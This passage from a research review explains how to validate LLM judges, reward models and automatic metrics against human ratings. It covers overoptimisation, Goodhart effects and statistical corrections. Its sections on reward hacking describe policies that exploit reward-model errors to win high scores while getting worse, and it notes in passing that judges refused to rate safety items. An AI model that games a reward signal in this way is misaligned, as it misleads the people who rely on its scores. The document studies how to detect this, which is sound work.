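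An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, includes a case study on toxic comments in which the choice of judge can depend on answers that were never collected. The published ratings combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. If nobody who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges for deciding which comments to remove, and matched people's decisions 61 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of them would have accepted it, Mistral Small was the best, matching people's decisions 84 per cent of the time, compared with 55 for Sonnet. The 30 per cent is an assumption, since nobody asked the raters, so the case study shows only that the choice of judge could be wrong.

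In the paper's simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. A decision based on a single person's rating differed from the decision of the whole population of raters on 30 per cent of items.

### Variation between tasks

An automated judge that agrees with human ratings on one task still needs testing on the next. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 rated items, and tested 11 models on it. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, one of the best models they tried. The ceiling is their estimate of how well a single human agrees with the combined human ratings.

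| Dataset and measure | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes (Spearman) | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Faithfulness of summaries (kappa) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| English–German translation, 2020 (Spearman) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Topical Chat conversations (kappa) | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot replies (kappa) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The ceilings show that noisy ratings can't explain the failures on conversations. Some of the low scores on safety questions occurred because models often refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a rating, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced those responses with random ratings.

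The model judges agreed more with non-experts than with experts on tasks with graded scores. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models might, but call this speculative. One of their datasets, in which judges choose which of two answers follows an instruction better, gives the idea some support. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on ordinary pairs but 0.58 on pairs designed so that the worse answer looked attractive. Mixtral 8x22B's kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.20.

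All the models agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues link this to models' preference for their own output. Because the two kinds of text came from different datasets with different questions, the comparison can't isolate that preference as a rewriting test can. Still, a judge validated on human writing may agree less with people when it grades chatbots.

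### Synthetic labels

Human ratings are scarce outside English. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tried to test metrics without them. They asked a language model to rewrite good reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5). A good metric should give lower scores to more damaged texts, so its correlation with the damage level can replace its correlation with human ratings. Eigler and colleagues used the method on metrics such as BLEU and COMET, not on language-model judges.

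To check the method, they ranked a set of metrics by their correlations with damage to the text and again by their correlations with human ratings, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which they call the meta-correlation. It reached 0.96 for questions answered in Czech. For news summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model did the damage and whether its prompt included examples. It was between 0.28 and 0.49 for translation from English into Czech. For translation from Czech into Ukrainian it was as high as 0.95, but partly because one family of metrics ignored Cyrillic letters and failed so badly that it was easy to rank.

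Even a perfect meta-correlation shows only that human ratings and synthetic damage put the metrics in the same order. If three metrics correlate with human ratings at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and with damage at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the meta-correlation is 1, but the correlations with damage make the metrics look much better than they are.

With this method, people do not have to rate every text in a new language. But it assumes that the model damaged the texts to the requested degree, that people would rank them in the same order, and that the damage resembles the mistakes real systems make. The last assumption is doubtful for the best systems, whose outputs differ in small ways that the six levels may not cover. Researchers also need some human ratings to find out whether a task is more like Czech questions or English summaries, and Eigler and colleagues say a pilot study may still be necessary.

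Testing a language-model judge on synthetic errors can also be circular. If the same model introduces the errors and then judges the texts, it may catch them because it can produce them itself. Synthetic errors are a useful screening test when a different model introduces them. A judge that misses an invented fact in a summary isn't ready for use, but one that catches it may still miss subtler problems.

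### Matching annotators and measuring quality

The case for treating judges as equal to annotators is much stronger than it was two years ago. In 49 of Omar and colleagues' 71 passes with the step-by-step prompt, replacing a human with the judge made the panel agree more. On one set of news summaries rated by experts, no model passed Calderon and colleagues' test unless its prompt included examples. In the 2026 study, replacing one of those experts with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65. Judges make mistakes, but they have to be compared with the annotators a project could actually hire, who also make mistakes, cost more and get tired.

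Those results support adding a judge to a human panel more clearly than they support replacing the panel. Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable, but averaging repeated ratings from one judge helps much less. When Elangovan and colleagues ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times on each MNLI item, its answers had an alpha of 0.96 with one another, but its majority answer had an alpha of only 0.72 with the human majority answer. The model mostly repeated the same mistakes. A sample of human ratings can help correct an average score or pass rate for such errors.

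As a second objection, Bavaresco and colleagues warn that humans and models can agree because they have the same biases. Even perfect agreement would not rule this out. A judge could, for example, share the preference for literal translations that Freitag and colleagues suspected in crowd workers. Omar and colleagues simulated a bias shared by the humans and the judge, and found that judges noisier than the humans still failed the test at least 95 per cent of the time. But the test cannot detect the shared bias itself, because it compares the judge only with people who have it.

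This objection matters little to a company that only wants to know which answers its customers like. To learn which answers are medically sound, a company should use doctors' ratings or check the answers against established facts.

ETS also used more than agreement with human scores to evaluate automated essay scoring. Williamson and colleagues recommended checking that the features a program measures are relevant to good writing, and that its scores relate to other measures of ability about as well as human scores do. Developers could run similar checks on a language-model judge. For instance, they could test whether the support replies it rates as helpful resolve more customers' problems than those it rates as unhelpful, and whether human ratings predict better which problems get resolved.

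## Validating reward models

A reward model that agrees with people about ordinary answers may still be a bad target for training, because training changes the answers. A developer can easily measure how often a reward model agrees with people's past choices, but it is much harder to find out whether people will like another model's answers after training has raised their reward score.

### Fitting scores to choices

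A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or a program has marked one answer as better. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores should predict the choice. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The right-hand side is the logistic function of r_A − r_B. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal. When one answer leads by one point, it is predicted to get 73 per cent of choices, and when it leads by three points, 95 per cent.

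Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a total, to which each pair of answers adds ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where r is the score the model gives an answer. A pair adds about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better. The formula also assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality. If half of the raters love answer A and hate B, and the other half feel the opposite, the model learns to score A and B equally, as if nobody had a preference.

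The usual test is accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of new pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher. Noise in the choices limits this accuracy. If every pair in the test had a true difference of one point, even a perfect reward model would match only 73 per cent of individual choices.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a harder version of the RewardBench test. In most of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent instead of 50. They mostly defined "good" by checking facts, mathematics or compliance with an instruction, rather than by asking which answer people liked. One domain uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer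 over another. The best model they list scored 84 per cent overall, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

### Accuracy and best-of-n

Developers mainly use reward models in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model the policy, and a common algorithm for adjusting it is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

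Asking people to judge every resulting policy is expensive, so most studies replace them with a second reward model, called the gold model, which labels the training pairs and scores the final answers. This gives researchers unlimited ratings, but it shows only how well one model can substitute for another.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models after reversing different shares of the preferences in the training data. They treated each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies for it. They calculated how much of the possible improvement in the gold score each proxy delivered. If optimising the gold model itself raises the gold score from 2 to 6, and optimising a proxy raises it from 2 to 5, the proxy has delivered three quarters of the possible improvement.

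The Spearman correlation between the proxies' accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore informative, but it does not reliably identify the best reward model. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate proxy each time and averaged the reciprocal of its rank by results, which gives 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Under PPO the average was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for choosing one of the nine proxies at random.

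The choice of test prompts also mattered. For best-of-n, reward models' accuracy on mathematical prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with 0.29 for their accuracy on ordinary chat. For PPO, even accuracy on mathematical prompts had a correlation of just 0.15 with results on mathematics.

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test of best-of-n. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, including ones for mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark results of the answers they picked.

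This is good evidence for using the benchmark to choose a reward model for best-of-n, with some limits. The 113 models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The answers came from a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which Malik and colleagues chose because stronger models got so many of their 16 attempts right that choosing among them made little difference. The correlation might be lower for a strong model. People also did not rate the selected answers.

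### Accuracy and reinforcement learning

The same benchmark poorly predicted how well reward models worked in training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models. The table groups the reward models by how they relate to the policy. The best-of-16 and PPO columns show average scores on different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on the PPO tasks.

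| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Over all 17 models, the benchmark score and the PPO result correlate at 0.72, but this depends on three weak outliers that Malik and colleagues had trained on reversed preferences and that no developer would use. Without them, the correlation is −0.72, mostly because the Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Within the first group, the PPO results hardly varied.

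Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should come from the same lineage as the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, so even a difference in later training seems to matter. But they tested only one policy and three reward models from one other lineage, which isn't enough to establish a general rule. The result is still a good reason to try a reward model on one's own policy before relying on its benchmark score.

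The distances between scores may also matter, and accuracy ignores them. Suppose one reward model scores a policy's three most likely answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both put the answers in the right order, so they are equally good for best-of-n. But in reinforcement learning, the second would barely change the policy. Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would fix this, unless it uses the rest of its range for answers that the policy rarely writes.

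Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the minimum time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores. The variance in the first example is 1,600 times that in the second, so the minimum time is nearly 12 times as long for the second reward model, other things being equal.

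They also tested the idea with a gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers and made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. The sixth ordered every pair of the policy's own answers correctly, while the other five ordered 59 to 66 per cent correctly. Yet the sixth improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training data, the variance of the models' scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28.

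Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the second correlation depends on the artificial sixth model. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers ranked the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters more in practice. It does show that perfect accuracy is not enough. Another experiment showed that high variance isn't enough either. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise to match.

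### Six reward models

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) claim that the newest of these benchmarks, *Personalized RewardBench*, predicts results better than earlier ones, but they have very little evidence. The benchmark tests whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. They then used some of the reward models for best-of-16 and PPO, and had a language model judge whether the resulting answers met that user's needs. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgments was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks.

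Ma and colleagues ranked only six reward models. If six models were ranked at random, the correlation would be at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 a quarter of the time. They report narrow confidence intervals, based on 767 to 1,074 pairs of answers per domain. These intervals show that they measured each reward model's accuracy precisely, but not that accuracy predicts results, which they tested on only six models.

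The least accurate of the six reward models averaged 54 per cent, only slightly better than guessing, but came second in both uses. The most accurate came first in both. A developer would have chosen well here by using the benchmark to pick the best model, but would have discarded the second-best model by using it to rule out the worst.

A reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it can also rise together. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models trained with a new method reached 85.5 per cent accuracy on creative writing, compared with 57.9 per cent for the best earlier models. Training Llama 3.1 8B with the new reward models raised its average on 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3 per cent. But success with one method doesn't show how well accuracy would predict the results of another.

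### Why selection changes the errors

A correlation describes the typical answer in a sample, but optimisation selects the most extreme one. This does no harm if the metric's errors are well behaved. Suppose scores and quality are both normally distributed, with correlation r. The expected quality of the top scorer among n answers is then r times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 100 that maximum is 2.51, so choosing by a metric with a correlation of only 0.5 still gives an answer expected to be 1.25 standard deviations better than average.

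Wen and colleagues model the proxy score in the same case as the gold score plus independent normal noise. Each extra point of proxy score then adds r² points of real quality on average. When r is 0.5, that is a quarter of a point, so the proxy score overstates the improvement fourfold. More selection still never makes the answers worse under this model.

Their experiments did not always follow this pattern. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell however strongly they selected. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, although the proxies had similar accuracies, so something other than independent noise must have affected the results.

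For example, take the metric with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit, a trick that gives it a higher score than any ordinary answer, and that the real quality of these answers is two standard deviations below average.

| Answers to choose from | Expected quality without exploits | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
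| 10 | 0.77 | 1% | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 10% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 63% | −0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | almost 100% | −2.00 |

Selection helps at first and then does harm, a pattern called overoptimisation. An ordinary validation study would probably miss the problem, since a random sample of 500 answers has a 61 per cent chance of containing no exploit. Even in a huge sample, the exploits would lower pairwise accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Consistent with this, Gehrmann cites a 2025 finding that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predicted later performance better than average scores did.

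Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally very large, can remove the gain from choosing high-scoring answers, even if the errors are independent of quality. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an answer scores 6. If the errors have the same normal distribution, a quality of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 6. If the probability density of large errors instead falls with the fourth power of their size, a quality of 0 with an error of 6 is more than five times as likely as the even split. This imbalance grows at higher scores, so the top-scoring answers are increasingly those with the largest errors rather than the highest quality.

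Developers often try to limit such damage by penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. The penalty works badly against a rare answer with an enormous score. Raising one answer's probability from one in a million to one in 100 produces a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If an error puts that answer's score 1,000 points above the average, the policy's average score rises by about 10 while 99 per cent of its answers stay as they were.

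In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the original model, despite a penalty for diverging from it. They also proved that when the errors are light-tailed, such as normally distributed ones, loosening the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real improvements. Their search for extreme scores in existing reward models gave results consistent with light tails.

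That is reassuring about enormous errors, but it doesn't rule out exploits. The exploit in the table only has to score slightly above the best ordinary answer. It does harm because the error occurs on bad answers, and studying only the error's size would not reveal that.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) defines its terms relative to a base policy, which determines the sample. A metric is a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy had. In one of the paper's examples, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes under typical human driving, but a policy optimised for average speed achieved a lower true reward than typical human drivers did.

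In the table, choosing the best of 1,000 answers is reward hacking by this definition, but choosing the best of 100 is not. Choosing the best of 100 still yields less than the normal formula predicts, so a developer who checked only for reward hacking would miss the early signs.

### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers have tried to predict where the gains end. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked the gold score as they optimised proxies by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for reinforcement learning:

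R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that value of d. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55.

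Best-of-n sampling can't easily move a policy to a KL divergence of 20, which would take more than a billion answers per prompt. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved further for the same gain or loss, so distances aren't interchangeable between methods. Even so, a reward model that works well for best-of-16 has been tested under only mild optimization pressure.

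Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given distance, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In that experiment, the penalty had no clear advantage over stopping training earlier.

The 2024 study found that the formula also fitted methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons instead of a gold model, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and its law accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variance in the results.

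These curves are useful for planning, such as deciding whether to buy more preference data. They are weaker evidence about where people would stop seeing an improvement. Both the proxy and its judge are language models, and they may share blind spots that people don't have. Even a curve that closely fits past experiments can't predict an exploit that didn't appear in them.

In recent studies, training against a reward model has sometimes lowered the policy's average score and sometimes raised it. Ma and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, and two of their six reward models left the policy with a lower average score than before training. One cut its score on arts and entertainment from 0.123 to 0.007. All six improved on the base policy in every domain when used for best-of-16. Malik and colleagues used a penalty and kept the best checkpoint from each run, and all nine of their well-matched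 reward models raised the policy's average score by more than five points. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to the penalty or the choice of checkpoints.

In Ma and colleagues' study, validating the judge raises the same problem as validating the reward models. The judge agreed with people on 97.5 per cent of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were easy. Each contrasted an answer written to meet a user's needs with one written to avoid them, and people had rated the two kinds about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting those needs. Such agreement is weak evidence that the judge can rate the strange answers that unrestrained training may produce.

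### Inspecting the maximiser

Before optimising a metric, a developer can check which object would score highest. For some structural formulas, this takes only a little algebra and no ratings. Birkhoff's measure for polygons is highest for the upright square, so a program that designed polygons to maximise it would always produce squares. This might suit tiles, but it would be useless for generating a varied set of ornaments.

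Reed (2013) used Birkhoff's measure as a fitness function to evolve vase designs. In an evolutionary search, a program makes many designs, keeps those with high fitness, varies them and repeats. The fitness function thus plays the same role as a reward model.

The vase study suggests two problems with using the measure this way. First, the measure takes so few values that most small changes to a design would leave its fitness unchanged and so would not guide the search. This resembles the low variance that slowed training in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Giving partial credit for near misses, as Staudek does, would help. Second, the measure leaves out Birkhoff's practical rule against very narrow necks, so nothing in a search on the measure alone would rule out the shapes that raters liked least.

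A search can find answers that a reward model scores very highly, even though nobody can calculate the highest-scoring answer for a model with billions of parameters. A developer could generate 10,000 answers to each of a few prompts and read the top 20, mixed with 20 ordinary answers so that the reader doesn't know which is which. A program can also edit answers repeatedly to raise their scores, which may find exploits too rare to appear in random samples. If the highest-scoring answers are all unusually long, flattering or repetitive, the developer has found a fault in the reward model before using it for training.

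A metric that fails this check can be rejected, but passing doesn't show that the metric is sound, because a short search may miss exploits that will appear in a long training run, and a careful reader may miss factual errors in a fluent answer.

### Rating outputs as optimisation increases

The most direct test is to optimise the metric to several increasing levels and ask people to rate the outputs from each. For best-of-n, the levels might be the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 answers. For reinforcement learning, they would be checkpoints saved at increasing KL divergence, and for evolved vases, the top designs after increasing numbers of generations. Raters should judge outputs from every level on the same prompts, without knowing the scores or the levels. If the proxy score keeps rising while the human ratings flatten or fall, the metric is no longer a reliable guide to quality beyond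 that point.

The ratings have to be new because the earlier ones are of different outputs. The raters may need to be different too. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that human approval is used to train the reward model and usually also to test the resulting policy, so the test can share the training signal's flaws. If the original raters preferred confident answers whether or not they were true, similar raters will approve of a policy that has learned to sound confident. Experts with time to check the facts are better raters for this test.

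Comparing each level with the one before it makes a decline easier to see. If people prefer the new outputs in 60 per cent of comparisons, about 190 independent comparisons give an 80 per cent chance of showing that the true figure isn't 50. For the same chance of detecting a slight decline, in which people prefer the new outputs 45 per cent of the time, a developer needs about 780. A developer who collects only 100 comparisons per level will probably detect a collapse but not the start of a decline.

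Average preferences can also hide a small number of terrible outputs. In the exploit example, 1 per cent of the answers selected as the best of 10 are exploits, but the selected answers look almost as good on average as they would without exploits. Raters should therefore also flag serious failures. If they find none in 300 randomly chosen outputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

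The developer should write down a stopping rule before seeing any results. For instance, the rule might allow a move to the next level only if people prefer its outputs to the previous level's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above 50 per cent, and serious failures stay below an agreed rate. If either condition fails, the developer goes back to the previous level. This rule will sometimes stop too early, because a small real gain can look uncertain, but stopping early usually does less harm than releasing a worse model.

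Checking several levels and keeping the best one makes its result look better than it is, so the chosen level needs a final comparison with the original model on new prompts. The test applies only to the combination of reward model, policy and training method tested. Changing any of them can produce new kinds of output, so raters then have to start again from the lowest level.

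## Combining a metric with human ratings

A metric that is too inaccurate to replace human ratings can still reduce how many ratings a project needs. The researcher scores every object with the metric, has people rate a random subset, and uses their ratings to correct the metric's average. The corrected average can estimate, for example, the overall quality of a system's translations or the gap between two systems, but the correction doesn't make the metric better at judging a single object.

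### Correcting the average

Suppose a company wants to know the average quality of 10,000 summaries on a scale from 0 to 100. A metric gives them an average of 72. People rate a random 100 of them, and their average rating is 65, but the metric's average for the same 100 is 75. The metric therefore scores these 100 summaries 10 points too high on average. If its average error is the same across all 10,000, the true average is 72 − 10, or 62.

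The company can reach the same answer by starting from the ratings. The metric's average is 3 points higher on the rated summaries than on the whole set, so the random draw probably picked slightly better summaries than usual, and the raters' 65 should come down a little. A weight, w, sets the size of the adjustment:

estimate = average rating + w × (metric's average on all objects − metric's average on rated objects)

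A weight of 1 gives 62 again, and with a weight of 0 the metric has no effect and the estimate is 65. The best weight is the slope of the line that predicts ratings from scores, which is the correlation r times the standard deviation of the ratings divided by that of the scores. If r is 0.48 and the standard deviations are 20 for the ratings and 15 for the scores, the weight is 0.64 and the estimate is 65 − 0.64 × 3, or 63.1.

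Statisticians call a metric in this role a control variate. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied the method to text metrics and proved that no unbiased method using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which makes the same kind of correction to any model's predictions and gives a confidence interval for the result.

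The metric's own bias doesn't bias the combined estimate. Over many random draws, the metric's average on the rated objects equals its average on all objects, so the adjustment averages zero whatever the metric measures. Estimating w from the same ratings adds a small bias, which soon becomes negligible as the number of ratings grows. This reasoning depends on choosing the rated objects at random. If staff rate only the summaries that customers complained about, the formula can't correct the estimate.

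### How many ratings a metric saves

With the best weight and many more metric scores than ratings, the number of ratings needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − r². A project that would need 100 ratings without the metric needs 96 if r is 0.20, 77 if r is 0.48 and 36 if r is 0.80. Halving the number requires an r of about 0.71. A bad weight can increase the number of ratings needed. If the scores and ratings have the same spread and r is 0.20, a weight of 1 raises it from 100 to 160.

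The saving also shrinks if people rate a large part of the collection. The exact saving is r² times the share of objects that nobody has rated, so a metric with an r of 0.80 saves 32 per cent instead of 64 if people rate half of the objects. It saves nothing if they rate everything, as they did in the vase study.

The r in these formulas is the correlation with the ratings the project will actually collect, including their noise. Chaganty and colleagues separate the two influences:

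share of ratings still needed = (1 − ρ² + γ) / (1 + γ)

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with noise-free ratings, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of real quality. For the vases, a single-rater reliability of 0.42 means γ is about 1.4. With one rating per vase, even a perfect metric would still require 58 of every 100 ratings. Birkhoff's measure, whose correlation with single ratings is about 0.13, would require 98.

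Chaganty and colleagues saved just 7 to 13 per cent of the cost of human evaluation on summaries and answers to questions. They estimated that even a perfect metric would still have required about a third of the ratings, and that the existing metrics would have required about two thirds if the ratings had been free of noise.

They also tried to reduce the noise by having people edit each summary until it was good, then measuring how much they changed. The ratio of noise variance to the variance from real differences between summaries was 0.36 for editing and 1.00 for ratings of overall quality. But editing cost about 40 cents per summary, while rating cost about 15. At those prices, the formula implies that editing gives more precision per dollar only if ρ is above about 0.99.

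### Ranking metrics by the annotation they save

Researchers can also compare metrics by how many human ratings they save. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) did this for translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. Because the aim in translation is usually to compare two systems, they took the difference between the systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores for each sentence. They then squared the correlation between these differences and averaged the result over all pairs of systems. The table gives the average share of human ratings each metric would save on six WMT collections, assuming many more metric scores than ratings. MetricX, like COMET, is a model trained on earlier human ratings.

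| Collection | Best metric | Saved by best metric | Saved by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | COMETKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | COMETKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

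These savings are small even for the best metrics, and a high system-level correlation doesn't guarantee a large saving. For Japanese to English, BLEU's average scores for 17 systems had a correlation of 0.94 with the human averages, but BLEU saves less than 2 per cent of the ratings. The metric with the highest system-level correlation, 0.99, ranked 19th of 35 by ratings saved. The saving depends on how well a metric predicts which system did better on each sentence, rather than on average.

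Because the measure squares the correlation, a metric that consistently prefers the worse translation also reduces the number of human ratings needed, so a large saving is not evidence that a metric agrees with people. But when Gao, Sicilia and Shi simulated smaller evaluations, metrics that scored higher on the measure did save more ratings. The correlation between score and savings ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the collection.

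They also showed that a metric can be very misleading without the correction. GEMBA, which prompts a language model for scores, gave very narrow 95 per cent confidence intervals for the gap between two systems, but only about 30 per cent of them contained the true gap. Combining GEMBA with human ratings raised that share to nearly 95 per cent, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

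Having people rate the same sentences from both systems often saves more ratings than using a metric does, and it did so in five of the six collections. Rating different sentences for each system would have required 16 to 181 per cent more ratings for the same precision, depending on the collection. Not using the best metric would have required 10 to 23 per cent more.

The usual significance test is unreliable when there are very few ratings. In simulations with 20 rated sentences and two equally good systems, it gave false positives 7 to 12 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5, because it does not account for the uncertainty in the estimated weight and variances. A permutation test that recalculates the weight on every shuffle kept the rate close to 5 per cent.

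### Judges weaker than the model they judge

Developers often want to evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt showed that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A judge that would also get 90 right marks each of the model's answers as correct if it matches the judge's own. In the best case, the judge's ten mistakes all fall on questions that the model got right, so it marks the model's ten wrong answers and ten of its right ones as wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, and 56 human labels combined with the verdicts give as precise an estimate as 100 labels alone. If the model and the judge were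 each right 99 per cent of the time, the number of labels needed would fall by just under half at best. But if they make the same mistakes, the judge passes every answer and its verdicts don't reduce the number of labels needed.

A judge that has the correct answers, or a tool for checking answers, can avoid this limit because its verdicts can be more accurate than the model's answers.

### Correcting a pass rate

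Many judges return only a pass or a fail. Suppose a judge passes 70 per cent of a chatbot's answers, and earlier tests found that it passes 90 per cent of good answers and fails 60 per cent of bad ones. It therefore passes 40 per cent of bad answers. If g is the true share of good answers, then 0.70 = 0.90g + 0.40(1 − g), which gives

g = (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction can be large. In Chaganty and colleagues' data, people judged 76 per cent of 1,455 answers to be correct, but only 21 per cent scored above 0.5 on a version of ROUGE. With 0.5 as the pass mark, 26 per cent of the correct answers and 5 per cent of the incorrect ones passed. The correction recovers the 76 per cent, but it divides by the difference between those two rates,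 about 0.21, so it also multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by nearly five.

The judge's error rates have to be measured on the same population as the new answers. If a newer chatbot makes subtler mistakes and the judge fails only 40 per cent of its bad answers, an observed pass rate of 70 per cent implies that a third of the answers are good, not 60 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and, in an extended version, lets them differ between kinds of output. This helps when a judge marks some kinds of answer better than others, but someone still has to measure those differences.

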